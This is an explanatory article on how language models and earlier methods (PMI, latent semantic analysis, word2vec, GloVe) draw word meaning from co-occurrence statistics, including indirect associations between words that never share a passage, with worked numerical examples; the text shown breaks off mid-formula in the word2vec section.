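# How statistical patterns in text, including correlations between correlations, give language models knowledge

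## Word counts, indirect association and many-word statistics

A language model is a computer program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. It learns to do this from a corpus, the text its developers train it on. The program reads the corpus as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, without a separate dictionary or list of facts. It can learn only from which tokens occur near which others and in what order. A trained model can still complete sentences about geography, medicine or car repair correctly, and much of the information it needs is implied by many weak regularities together rather than stated in any single passage. Two words that never occur in the same passage may still occur among the same neighbours, which is evidence that the words are related.

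### Contexts as evidence of meaning

The distributional hypothesis is that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The linguist Zellig Harris worked it out in some detail in *Distributional Structure* (1954). He defined a word's environment as the other elements of an utterance, each in its own position, and the word's distribution as the sum of all its environments. He argued that differences in meaning correlate with differences in distribution.

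In Harris's example, *oculist* and *eye-doctor* turn up in almost the same environments as a corpus grows. The exceptions are mostly sentences about the words themselves, such as one explaining that an oculist is an eye-doctor with a fancier title. *Lawyer* shares fewer of these environments, since people seldom write about having their eyes examined by a lawyer. Harris used the difference between two words' environments as a rough measure of their difference in meaning. He defined synonyms as words whose environments are almost identical except chiefly in sentences that contain both. The evidence that *oculist* and *eye-doctor* mean the same thing therefore comes from sentences that contain only one of them.

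Harris thought that meaning involves more than distribution. He wrote that the structures of form and meaning resemble each other in various respects but are not identical, and that a linguist can get only an approximate list of the words that occur with a given word, with almost no indication of the rarer ones. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the oculist pair to Harris, doubted that anyone could establish distributional correlates of meaning at all.

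The slogan that later researchers quote most is "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", which the British linguist J. R. Firth wrote in *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955* (1957). His example was the word *ass*, which English speakers of his day habitually used in phrases like "you silly ass", and he counted that habitual company as one of the word's meanings. Similarly, *cows* goes with *milk* and *tigresses* does not, which helps distinguish the two animals without a definition. Firth called such pairings collocations and described the relation between their words as mutual expectancy.

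Textbooks usually cite Harris and Firth side by side, but their examples rest on different evidence. Firth's *cows* and *milk* occur in the same sentence, while Harris's *oculist* and *eye-doctor* mostly occur in separate sentences of the same kind. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022), a close reading of both men, shows that they also disagreed about what a context is. Harris wanted to describe language completely without drawing on history or meaning from outside it. Firth treated collocation as one of several levels of analysis, and started from what he called the context of situation: the people taking part, what they do, the objects around them and the effect of what they say. Later computational research continued to use collocations but mostly ignored the situation. A model trained on text alone has access to this wider context only where somebody has written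 it down.

### Predicting the next letter or word

Language models also grew out of an engineering problem. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Claude Shannon (1948) asked how briefly a message can be encoded. To answer this, he treated text as the output of a random process that picks one symbol at a time, with probabilities that depend on the symbols already picked. The simplest way to specify such a process is a table of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive symbols (today, the symbols are tokens). A table of two-letter runs, for example, gives the probability that *h* follows *t*.

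Shannon demonstrated the idea by generating imitation English. When he chose each letter based on the two before it, he got pronounceable nonsense such as "demonstures" and "reptagin". He then chose each word according to how often it follows the previous one. The result wanders, but it contains the stretch "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which he thought not at all unreasonable. He also noticed that his samples resemble English over about twice the length of the sequences used to generate them. Statistics on word pairs yield plausible sequences of four or more words, because neighbouring pairs overlap and constrain each other.

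Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, measured how predictable English is by asking people to guess text, since a speaker of a language "possesses, implicitly, an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language". One reader guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, learning the right letter after each miss, and got 89 of 129 letters right. Most of the misses came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where a sentence can still continue in several ways. In a variant that let a reader keep guessing until right, the first guess was correct for 79 of 102 symbols. Guesses were much more accurate with longer context. With no preceding letters, the best first guess (a space) is right about 18 per cent of the time, which rises to 29 per cent with one letter and was 80 per cent with a hundred.

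Shannon measured predictability using entropy, the average uncertainty about the next symbol. One bit of entropy is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options. An alphabet of 26 equally likely letters has an entropy of 4.7 bits per letter. Accounting for how common each letter is lowers this to 4.14 bits, accounting for pairs of letters lowers it to 3.56, and accounting for triples lowers it to about 3.3. With a hundred letters of context, Shannon estimated that the entropy was on the order of one bit per letter.

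Developers train present-day language models on the same guessing game, with tokens in place of letters. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program checks how much probability went to the token that actually comes next. The surprise at that token is the negative logarithm of its probability: 1 bit if the model gave it a half, 3 bits if it gave it an eighth. The average over the text is the loss:

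loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ P(token t | the tokens before it)

T is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. Most researchers use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. Lower loss means better prediction. If the model's probabilities matched the true ones exactly, its expected loss would equal Shannon's entropy, the lowest expected loss any model can have.

To lower the loss, training repeatedly makes small changes to a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns the text so far into probabilities. Words enter the calculation as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Some methods give each word a static vector, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A language model also computes new numbers, called activations, for each text it processes. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics*, illustrate the difference with the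 word *ape*, whose activations differ between a sentence about an ape eating a banana and one about a fighter who "went ape mode".

### Measuring direct association

Counting is the most transparent way to find the regularities that language models use to predict text. Two words co-occur when they appear in the same stretch of text, which may be a window of a few words, a sentence or a whole document. A co-occurrence matrix is a table with a row and a column for every word, where each cell gives the number of times the row's word and the column's word co-occur. Each row is then a vector that represents one word by how often it appears with each of the others.

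Raw counts mislead, because common words co-occur with everything. What matters is whether two words co-occur more often than their frequencies would lead one to expect. The standard measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, took it over from information theory and applied it to newspaper text:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

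P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of the two words, estimated by dividing each word's count by the size of the corpus. P(x, y) is the probability of finding them together. If the words are independent, P(x, y) equals P(x) × P(y), so the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. A positive PMI means that the words occur together more often than they would by chance, and each additional point doubles the fraction.

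In 44,344,077 words of news reports from 1988, *set* occurs 13,046 times and *off* 20,693 times. Multiplying these counts and dividing by the size of the corpus gives about 6 expected joint occurrences, but Church and Hanks counted 463. The ratio is about 76, and its base-2 logarithm gives the pair a score of 6.2. *Set about*, with 16 joint occurrences, scores −0.6. In a smaller corpus, *doctors* and *nurses* score 10.7, while *doctor* and *with* score about 1. These scores are somewhat too high because Church and Hanks looked for the second word anywhere in a five-word window, which gave it four chances to appear. Correcting for this subtracts 2 from every score, leaving *set off* well above chance and *doctor* and *with* slightly below it.

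PMI is unreliable when counts are small, which matters for everything built on it. Church and Hanks ignored all pairs with five or fewer joint occurrences for this reason. A count of zero is even harder to interpret. Two words that each occur ten times per million would co-occur by chance about once in ten billion words, so a corpus of 44 million words will normally contain no joint occurrence whether their association is negative, zero or mildly positive. Most pairs of words in any vocabulary are in this position, so their direct association is unknown and a reader of the table has to look for evidence elsewhere.

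### Indirect association

Researchers often say that such evidence lies in "higher-order" statistics, but the phrase is confusing because it has two meanings. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen describe methods that derive a second-order space from the patterns in a table of first-order co-occurrences. Here, order means the number of steps, first from a word to its neighbours and then from those neighbours to another word. In Shannon's second-order and third-order approximations to English, order means the number of symbols his tables took jointly. It is safer to use "indirect association" for links between words through shared neighbours, and "many-word statistics" for regularities in the joint occurrence of three or more words that pair counts cannot show.

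In a small invented corpus, *gears* occurs 8 times with *car* and 4 times with *road*, and *brakes* occurs 6 times with *car* and 3 times with *road*. *Gears* and *brakes* never occur together, but they are indirectly associated because both occur with *car* and *road*.

| | gears | brakes | car | road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gears | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| brakes | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The cell for *gears* and *brakes* is zero, so the two words have no direct association. But their rows are proportional, with *car* twice as frequent as *road* in both. The usual measure of this similarity is the cosine, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. To calculate it, one multiplies the rows cell by cell, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the rows' lengths. The sum is 8 × 6 + 4 × 3 = 60. The *gears* row has length √(8² + 4²) = √80 and the *brakes* row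 has length √(6² + 3²) = √45, so the product of the lengths is √3600 = 60. The cosine is therefore 60/60 = 1, the highest possible value, which means the two words are interchangeable when judged by the words they occur with.

The number 60 is also the number of two-step paths from *gears* to *brakes*, if each co-occurrence counts as one link between two words. Eight links join *gears* to *car* and six join *car* to *brakes*, which gives 8 × 6 = 48 paths through *car*. Another 4 × 3 = 12 go through *road*. Multiplying the full co-occurrence matrix by itself counts these paths for all pairs of words at once, and the cell for *gears* and *brakes* in the squared matrix holds 60 where the original held 0. The squared matrix also contains the 80 and the 45, which are the numbers of two-step paths from each word back to itself, so the cosine can be calculated from this matrix alone. Higher powers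 of the matrix count longer paths, which link words whose neighbours are different but have neighbours in common.

In practice, the raw counts need reweighting before rows are compared. Suppose that *gears* also occurs 100 times with *the*, and so does *sonata*, which never occurs with *car* or *road*. The cosine of their two rows is 0.996, even though they share only *the*, the most common word in English. Replacing each count with its PMI largely removes the problem, because *the* occurs near most words about as often as expected by chance. Comparing these rows measures correlations between correlations, since each cell measures how strongly two words are associated, and the cosine measures how similar two words are in their associations with all the others.

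The method works on real speech. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen review a series of studies from the 1990s in which Nick Chater, Martin Redington and colleagues applied it to what parents say to small children. For each of the 1,000 most frequent words, they counted how often each of 150 very common words appeared in each of the two positions before it and the two after it, which gave a row of 600 numbers. They then grouped words with similar rows. Nouns ended up with nouns and verbs with verbs, though the program had no grammar. A cluster of foods among the nouns included *playdough*, because children put it in their mouths and adults talk to them about it accordingly. This mistake shows that similar rows reflect how people talk about things, and only indirectly what those things are. Many other small clusters contained words with little connection in meaning.

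Latent semantic analysis, a method from the late 1980s, made indirect association central to a theory of how people learn words. All techniques in this family, however elaborate, use only the table of pair counts, so they don't need the corpus once the table is complete.

### Many-word statistics

Discarding the corpus loses some regularities entirely. For example, suppose that in 1,000 passages, the words A and B each appear in half, independently of each other, and a third word, C, appears in exactly the passages that contain either A or B but not both.

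| Passages | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | present | present | absent |
| 250 | present | absent | present |
| 250 | absent | present | present |
| 250 | absent | absent | absent |

Each word appears in 500 passages, and each pair of words appears together in 250. The PMI of A and C is therefore log₂ [0.25 / (0.5 × 0.5)] = log₂ 1 = 0. The other two pairs also have a PMI of 0, so no two of the words are associated. But knowing whether each of two words is in a passage is enough to tell whether the third is. For example, a passage with A but not B must contain C, and a passage with both B and C cannot contain A.

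Cosines and squared matrices do not help either. In a second corpus of 1,000 passages, C could be scattered at random so that each of the eight combinations of the three words occurs 125 times. Every word would again appear in 500 passages and every pair in 250. The two corpora would then have identical tables of pair counts, so any calculation that starts from the table would give the same result for both, however many steps it takes. Only counting triples would distinguish them, because all three words occur together in 125 passages of the random corpus and in none of the other.

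Training a model to predict text pushes it to learn the difference, because the difference affects the loss. Suppose the model has to predict whether C will appear. Without information about A or B, its loss is 1 bit, as with a coin toss. Knowing only one of them leaves the loss at 1 bit, while knowing both reduces it to 0. A model can't achieve this reduction if it only adds up evidence, with a starting score for C, a fixed amount added when A is present and another fixed amount added when B is present. The score would have to be high with A alone and with B alone, but low with both and with neither. No choice of amounts works, because the two scores that should be high always have the same sum as the two that should be low. The model also has to take account of whether A and B appear together.

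Words in real prose don't behave quite like A, B and C, which raises the question of how much of real language has this kind of structure. Stephens and Bialek (2010), in *Statistical mechanics of letters in words*, studied this question for English spelling. They chose spelling as a hard test because it seems full of rules that involve several letters at once, such as "i before e except after c". They took the four-letter words in a collection of Jane Austen's writings and measured how far their entropy falls below what it would be if the letters in the four positions were independent. This shortfall, the multi-information, measures all the structure, in pairs and larger groups alike. In the example of A, B and C it is 1 bit, none of which comes from pairs. In Austen's four-letter words it is about 7.2 bits.

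Stephens and Bialek then built the most random distribution of letters that reproduces the frequency of every pair of letters in every pair of positions. It captured 92 per cent of the multi-information. It gave about the right probability to *edge* and *itch*, although their endings seem to need a rule about three letters. About 15 per cent of its probability went to strings that do not occur in the corpus, and a fifth of those were real English words that Austen did not use, such as *mast* and *tome*. Pair counts can evidently capture much of the structure of words when a model applies them all at once, which fits Shannon's remark that his samples stayed coherent beyond the range of his tables.

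Further evidence is needed to extend this result to sentences. When Stephens and Bialek counted each word once, whatever its frequency, the pairs' share dropped to 79 per cent. The share also fell with word length, from 94 per cent for three-letter words to 89 per cent for four-letter words and 84 per cent for five-letter words in a large corpus of American English. Most sentences have more than five words, and the positions of those words are much less fixed than those of letters in a word.

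There are also too many combinations of words to count separately. An alphabet of 26 letters has 17,576 possible triples, which can be counted given enough text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion ordered pairs and 125 trillion ordered triples. Nearly all the triples, including most of the sensible ones, would be missing from any corpus, and counting works even less well for groups of four or five words. A method that keeps a separate count for each combination therefore can't capture many-word statistics. A model can learn them only if it treats similar combinations alike, so that learning from a sentence about gears also changes its predictions for sentences about brakes. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, do this by computing activations from the words of a passage in combination.

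## How latent semantic analysis learned about words from passages that omit them, 1988 to 1997

Latent semantic analysis began in 1988 as a method for searching documents. A search for *car* misses a document that mentions only automobiles. Such mismatches are common, since a hundred people asked to name a computer command come up with almost 30 different names on average. The method compares words by the other words they occur with, so it can match a query to a document that uses different words. Landauer, Laham and Foltz report in *Learning Human-like Knowledge by Singular Value Decomposition* that it improved retrieval by 20 to 30 per cent over otherwise identical systems.

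In *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (1997), Landauer and Dumais, two of the developers of latent semantic analysis, applied it to a puzzle about how children learn words. They estimated that older American schoolchildren learn 10 to 15 words a day, mostly from reading, and read about 50 paragraphs a day. But when researchers tested children before and after reading, the children went from wrong to right on only about one word per 20 paragraphs, or 2.5 words a day. Landauer and Dumais suspected that these tests missed most of the learning because they covered only words in the text. Reading a passage might also improve a child's knowledge of words that are not in it.

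### From counts to vectors

The method starts with a table that has a row for every word and a column for every passage, usually about a paragraph long. Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the passage. The first of two adjustments replaces each count f with ln(1 + f), so that each repetition within a passage adds less than the one before. Two occurrences of a word count as 1.10 in total if they are in the same passage, and as 0.69 each if they are in different passages.

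It also divides each row by the word's entropy across passages, which measures how uncertain one would be about which passage an occurrence of the word came from. A word spread evenly over 8 passages has an entropy of 3 bits, and one spread evenly over 8,192 has 13 bits, so a single occurrence of the first word weighs more than four times as much as one of the second. Like PMI, this gives less weight to words such as *the*.

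The next step is singular value decomposition, a standard technique of matrix algebra that rewrites a table as a sum of simpler patterns. In each pattern, every word has one weight and every passage has one weight:

value(word i, passage j) = Σ sₖ × wᵢₖ × cⱼₖ

The sum runs over the patterns k. The weight of word i in pattern k is wᵢₖ, the weight of passage j is cⱼₖ, and sₖ is the singular value, which measures the pattern's strength. With all the patterns, the sum reproduces the table exactly. Latent semantic analysis keeps only the strongest few hundred, called dimensions. The resulting table approximates the original with the smallest possible sum of squared errors for that number of patterns.

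A table of six words and four passages shows the effect of a cut from four dimensions to two. It leaves out the weighting for simplicity. Each cell gives the original count, followed by the value after the cut.

| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Passage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gears | 1 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| brakes | 0 → 0.5 | 1 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| car | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
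| violin | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.5 |
| sonata | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.5 | 1 → 0.5 |
| piano | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

*Gears* and *brakes* never share a passage, so the cosine of their original rows is 0. After the cut, their rows are identical and the cosine is 1, while the cosine of *gears* and *violin* stays at 0. Because the columns are passages, not neighbouring words, comparing the original rows detects only direct association, and the indirect association between *gears* and *brakes* appears only after the cut.

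The reason lies in the patterns. For each word in the first two passages, one can count how many passages it shares with each of the others, and put the number of passages that contain it on the diagonal:

| | gears | brakes | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| gears | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| brakes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| car | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Multiplying this matrix by the pattern (1, 1, 2) gives (3, 3, 6), the same pattern stretched by a factor of 3. Such a pattern is an eigenvector of the matrix. Another is (1, −1, 0), which the matrix leaves unchanged, so its factor is 1. The singular values are the square roots of these factors. The stronger pattern gives *gears* and *brakes* the same weight because both occur with *car*. The cut removes the weaker pattern, which gives them opposite weights because they occur in different passages.

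Landauer and Dumais give a less tidy example, using the titles of nine technical reports, five about how people use computers and four about graph theory, a branch of mathematics. *Human* never shares a title with *user* or with *minors*, a term from graph theory. In the raw counts, the row for *human* has a correlation of −0.38 with the row for *user* and −0.29 with the row for *minors*, so *human* looks slightly less related to *user* than to *minors*. Reducing the data to two dimensions changes these correlations to 0.94 and −0.83. It also gives *trees* a value of 0.66 for the title "Graph minors: A survey", which does not contain the word, because other titles about graphs do.

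### Why fewer dimensions can improve the estimates

Landauer and Dumais use a story about three houses to explain how discarding data can improve a measurement. Jack looks down from a hill and tells Jill by telephone that he estimates house A is 5 units from B and 5 from C, and that B and C are 8 apart. Jill draws a triangle. Then Jack mentions that all three houses stand on one straight, flat road, so the longest distance must equal the sum of the other two. His estimates can't all be right, and Jill changes them to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Knowing the number of dimensions has let her correct every distance at once without a new measurement. If the road were curved or hilly, the same correction would add error.

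Co-occurrence counts, like Jack's estimates, are affected by chance, because any sample of text contains accidental patterns. A program that has to fit tens of thousands of words into 300 dimensions can't reproduce all of these patterns. Each word's position depends on the positions of all the others, so changing a single count usually changes every word's vector. The program keeps the accidental patterns if it has too many dimensions, while too few force it to give similar vectors to words that have little in common.

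If associations correspond to distances, the same reasoning explains why psychologists in the 1960s had little success predicting the association between X and Z from the associations of X with Y and of Y with Z. Suppose that X is 2 units from Y, and Y is 2 units from Z. The distance from X to Z could then be anything from 0 to 4. If all three points are on a straight line, it must be either 0 or 4. If a fourth point is 1 unit from X and 3 from Z, the distance must be 4, because X and Z can't be in the same place if they are different distances from that point. Each additional point narrows the possibilities further, so it helps to fit all the distances together.

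### The synonym test

Landauer and Dumais tested the method on 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students. They took up to the first 2,000 characters of each of 30,473 articles, which gave samples averaging 151 words. The table had 60,768 rows, one for each word that appeared in at least two samples.

The test consisted of 80 questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, which many foreign applicants to American colleges have to take. Each question gives a word, and the applicant picks which of four alternatives is closest to it in meaning. The program chose the alternative whose vector had the highest cosine with the given word's vector. With about 300 dimensions it got 64.4 per cent right, while applicants from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5 per cent on the same questions. The program's cosines for the wrong alternatives also correlated (0.44) with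 how often the applicants chose them. Landauer and colleagues later got the same result with a similar amount of newswire text.

The score depended heavily on the number of dimensions. Landauer and Dumais corrected these scores for guessing, so random answers would score 0 and the 64.4 per cent becomes 52.5.

| Dimensions | Score, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 13% |
| around 300 | 45–53% |
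| 30,473 (no reduction) | 16% |

The bottom row is the score for direct association alone. Landauer and Dumais note that, because of the weighting, this score is close to what a mutual information analysis would give. They chose the best number of dimensions by its score on the test itself, which somewhat inflates the peak. But they also fitted separate trends to the points on either side of the peak, leaving out the peak itself, and found a clear rise and a clear fall, which luck in choosing one setting would not produce.

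Direct association can do much better with more text. *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarity* (Lemaire and Denhière, 2008) cites a study in which Peter Turney scored 73.75 per cent on the same 80 questions, without correction for guessing. Turney compared the number of web pages containing both words with the numbers containing each. Critics replied that synonyms often share a page because writers avoid repeating themselves, so a synonym test makes this approach look better than it is. Still, a program that can count words across the whole web seems to need indirect association less than one with 4.6 million words of text.

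The encyclopedia vectors also place the digits 1 to 9 in numerical order along the main direction in which they differ, spaced roughly by their logarithms. The same spacing fits how long people take to judge which of two digits is larger. Larger digits are rarer in English, so word frequency may explain part of this result. Other researchers have since recovered the locations of cities from text.

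### Gains from passages that omit the word

To find out how much the program learned about a word from passages without it, Landauer and Dumais separately varied the number of passages containing the word and the total number of passages. They controlled the first by replacing each tested word with a nonsense word in a limited number of passages, on average from 2 to about 22, and then testing the nonsense word in its place. This kept the word's natural surroundings. They varied the total from 2,500 passages to the full 30,473 by adding or removing passages that contained none of the test words.

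They measured knowledge of a word by how far its cosine with the right answer exceeded its average cosine with the wrong ones, in units of the spread among the wrong ones. This score, z, rose with both quantities, and a simple formula fitted the results closely:

z = 0.128 × log₁₀(0.076 T) × log₁₀(31.91 S)

T is the total number of text samples and S is the number that contain the word. Because the formula multiplies the two logarithms, a new sample containing a word adds more to the program's knowledge of that word if the program has already processed a lot of other text.

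Landauer and Dumais then applied the formula to an imaginary seventh-grader who has read 25,000 samples, using counts of how often words occur in school texts. For a word she has met twice, a third meeting raises z from 0.758 to 0.832 and her chance of answering a question about it correctly by about 3 percentage points. A passage without the word raises her chance by only about 7 in a million. But she has met nearly 12,000 words twice, and almost all of them are missing from any given passage. Together, these small gains add about 0.08 words per passage to her expected vocabulary, compared with about 0.01 from the words in this group that do appear in the passage.

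Summed over the whole vocabulary, each paragraph adds about 0.05 words through the words it contains and 0.15 through the words it omits. At 50 paragraphs a day, the total is about 10 words a day, close to the rate at which children learn them. Three quarters of this gain comes from passages that don't contain the word being learned.

The three-quarters figure is approximate because it compares passages of different lengths. The indirect gain of 0.15 is for an encyclopedia sample, which averages 151 words, while the direct gain of 0.05 is for a 70-word paragraph. If both were 151 words long, the direct gain would be about 0.11 and the indirect share about 60 per cent. Indirect learning would still account for most of the gain, but this share is calculated from a fitted formula rather than observed in children.

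The formula also can't show that children learn this way. Unger (2023) argues in *No frills* that infants and children may learn mainly simple co-occurrences, and that the language they hear contains enough of these for them to learn which words are similar in meaning. The experiment is better evidence that an encyclopedia contains a good deal of information about a word in articles that never use it, and that a fairly simple calculation can extract it.

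### Which indirect associations matter

Two words can be indirectly associated through one shared neighbour or through a longer chain. Kontostathis and Pottenger (2006), in *A framework for understanding Latent Semantic Indexing (LSI) performance*, proved that latent semantic analysis, called latent semantic indexing in document search, draws on such chains. In the table of six words, *gears* and *brakes* became similar because *car* links them. No chain connects *gears* with *violin*, and their similarity is zero after the cut.

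Lemaire and Denhière measured how much the chains contribute by adding text one paragraph at a time from a 3.2-million-word corpus of French texts for and by children. In *A semantic space for modeling children's semantic memory*, Denhière, Lemaire and colleagues (2008) found that the vectors from the full corpus matched the average score of second-grade children on a vocabulary test, with 53 per cent of answers correct. Lemaire and Denhière began with 2,000 paragraphs and spent three weeks of computation rerunning the whole analysis after each of the next 11,637, recording how the cosines of 28 pairs of words changed.

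The cosine of *acheter* (buy) and *magasin* (shop) rose from −0.07 to 0.51, a gain of 0.58. Sorting the paragraphs by what they contained divides the gain as follows:

| Content of the paragraph | Change in cosine |
|---|---|
| both words | +0.73 |
| *acheter* only | −0.10 |
| *magasin* only | −0.19 |
| neither, but at least three words that had occurred with both | +0.11 |
| neither, with only longer chains | +0.03 |

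Direct co-occurrence dominates here, and Lemaire and Denhière conclude that longer chains raise similarity only slightly. This does not necessarily contradict the estimate of three quarters, because the two studies measured different things. Lemaire and Denhière followed words that children name as each other's closest associates, which often occur together. Landauer and Dumais added up tiny gains over an entire vocabulary, in which most words are rare. Indirect association matters most where direct evidence is missing. For instance, in 24 million words of the newspaper *Le Monde* from 1999, *internet* occurs 131 times and *web* 94 times, but the two never appear in the same paragraph.

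Longer chains of association may be more useful for grammar than for meaning. Kelly, Ghafurian and colleagues (2020), in *Indirect Associations in Learning Semantic and Syntactic Lexical Relationships*, built a model that processes a corpus several times. On the first pass, each word's label is a random vector, and the model builds a second vector for the word from the labels of the words around it. On the next pass, it uses those second vectors as the labels. If *soar* and *fly* got similar vectors on the first pass, the model now treats them as similar neighbours when it builds vectors for other words.

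In a test with nine short sentences, *eagles* occurred only in "eagles soar over trees" and *birds* only in "birds fly above forest". The two words shared no neighbours, and their cosine similarity was −0.01 after one reading. Other sentences had made *soar* similar to *fly*, *over* similar to *above* and *trees* similar to *forest*. These similarities formed a four-step chain from *eagles* to *birds*, which raised the cosine to 0.20 after the second reading and 0.33 after the third.

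Kelly and colleagues then trained the model on 145 million words from novels and had it sort words by their most common part of speech. It was right for 53 per cent of words after one reading and 62 per cent after two, mainly because it confused fewer nouns with adjectives. Accuracy then fell to 61 per cent after the third reading and 58 per cent after the fourth. The second reading raised the cosine between *focusing* and *derived*, for example, from −0.10 to 0.86. These words mean quite different things, but both can be a verb or an adjective.

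The second reading also slightly improved the model's accuracy at reordering scrambled seven-word sentences, from 57.1 to 59.2 per cent. Most of this benefit came from longer sequences. A phrase like "you are as gregarious as a locust" may occur only once in a corpus, but after enough readings it resembles "he was as strong as an ox", so the model can use one to evaluate the other. Latent semantic analysis could not make this comparison, which depends on word order.

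### Word order and words with several senses

Latent semantic analysis ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. This may matter little for judging what a text is about. When Landauer and colleagues used the method to grade student essays about the heart, its grades correlated 0.80 with the average grades of two expert readers, whose own grades correlated 0.83 with each other. The loss is serious for other purposes. The average cosine was 0.18 for antonyms and 0.17 for synonyms, against 0.01 for unrelated words, so a high cosine doesn't distinguish antonyms such as *hot* and *cold* from synonyms such as *hot* and *warm*. A single similarity score also can't express that one thing causes another.

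The method also gives each word one vector for all its senses, as does its best-known successor, word2vec. In the encyclopedia vectors, *fly* has a cosine of 0.69 with *insect* and 0.53 with *airplane*, but only 0.02 with *ball*, so the baseball sense is practically absent. Yet when Landauer and Dumais averaged the vectors of all the words in "The player caught the high fly to left field", the result was closer to *ball* (0.37) than to *insect* (0.17), because the surrounding words supplied the missing sense. Landauer and Dumais suggested that a reader might use only the part of a word's vector that fits the rest of the passage, so that *cells* would mean rooms in a sentence about monks and biological cells in a sentence about mitochondria. They did not build a model that does this.

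## How word vectors turned pair counts into analogies, 2013 to 2025

Latent semantic analysis builds a table of word counts and then simplifies it. Word2vec, a program that Google researchers released in 2013, produces static word vectors without building a table. It reads through a corpus and keeps adjusting the vectors so that they better predict which words occur near each other. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) reported in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* that one machine could train on more than 100 billion words in a day.

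They also reported the surprising result that adding and subtracting word vectors can complete analogies. Subtracting the vector for *Spain* from the vector for *Madrid* and adding the vector for *France* gives a result close to *Paris*. The best-known example is *king* − *man* + *woman*, which gives a result close to *queen*. Word2vec trains only on pairs of nearby words and has no explicit objective for analogies, so researchers spent the next decade working out why the arithmetic works.

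### Training on real and random pairs

Word2vec gives every word two vectors, one for its role as the word in focus and one for its role as a neighbour. To score a pair, the program multiplies the focus word's vector w and the neighbour's vector c coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The sum is the dot product, w · c. The program converts it into a probability that the pair comes from the corpus:

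P(real) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · c))

A dot product of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, 3 gives 95 per cent, and −3 gives 5 per cent.

For each real pair, such as *France* and *Paris*, the program makes k fake pairs by combining *France* with words it draws at random. It then changes the vectors slightly to raise the probability of the real pair and lower the probabilities of the fakes. Without the fakes, it could succeed by making every dot product large. Mikolov and colleagues recommended a k of 5 to 20 for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones. The program also skips many occurrences of very common words, because finding *the* near *France* is much less informative than finding *Paris* there.

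Vectors with 300 dimensions, trained on a billion words of news, solved 61 per cent of a set of analogies. The analogies covered facts, such as countries and their capitals, and grammar (*quick* is to *quickly* as *slow* is to *slowly*). The sum of the vectors for *Russia* and *river* was also close to the vector for *Volga River*, which the program treated as a single token. Mikolov and colleagues explained that the vectors relate to the logarithms of probabilities, so adding two words' vectors roughly multiplies the probabilities of their neighbours. Only words likely to appear near both *Russia* and *river* score highly.

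In 2014, Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning returned to counting with GloVe. It builds a co-occurrence matrix, then looks for vectors that make the dot product for each pair of words, plus one extra number for each word, match the logarithm of the pair's count. It gives less weight to errors on rare pairs and leaves out pairs that never occur. The extra numbers account for how common each word is, so the dot product comes close to the pair's PMI.

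### The table behind word2vec

Word2vec turns out to approximate PMI as well. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that its training objective is best satisfied when, for every pair of words,

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

The proof works one pair at a time. Suppose that a pair occurs 300 times in the corpus and that chance alone would produce it 20 times. With k = 5, the program also generates it about 100 times as a fake. About 300 of every 400 appearances are therefore real, so the best probability the program can assign to the pair being real is 75 per cent. That requires a dot product of ln 3, the logarithm of the odds of 300 to 100. The pair's PMI is ln (300/20) = ln 15, and subtracting ln k, which is ln 5, also gives ln 3.

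This argument assumes that the program can set each dot product independently of the others, which takes far more dimensions than anyone uses. Levy and Goldberg had a vocabulary of 189,533 words, but their vectors had at most 1,000 dimensions. As in latent semantic analysis, the vectors can therefore only approximate the table, and words with similar rows end up with similar vectors. This is how the vectors come to reflect indirect associations, even though each training step uses a single pair.

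The proof leaves open which approximation word2vec finds. Levy and Goldberg compared it with singular value decomposition, the method behind latent semantic analysis, on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. Pairs that never occur have a PMI of minus infinity, so for the decomposition they replaced all negative values with 0. They argued that people easily think of positive associations such as *Canada* and *snow*, but rarely of negative ones such as *Canada* and *desert*.

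The decomposition matched human ratings of word similarity slightly better than word2vec did, with a best correlation of 0.69 against 0.67 on one standard set. But it solved only 45 per cent of grammatical analogies, while word2vec solved 63 per cent. Levy and Goldberg suspected that weighting caused the difference, because word2vec gives more weight to frequent pairs while the decomposition weights every cell equally.

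### Patterns learned one after another

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out the approximation for a slightly simplified version of word2vec. They gave each word one vector instead of two, replaced the loss with a simpler formula that is accurate for short vectors, and chose convenient weights for the pairs. The simplified program then fits a normalised co-occurrence matrix, M*:

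M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

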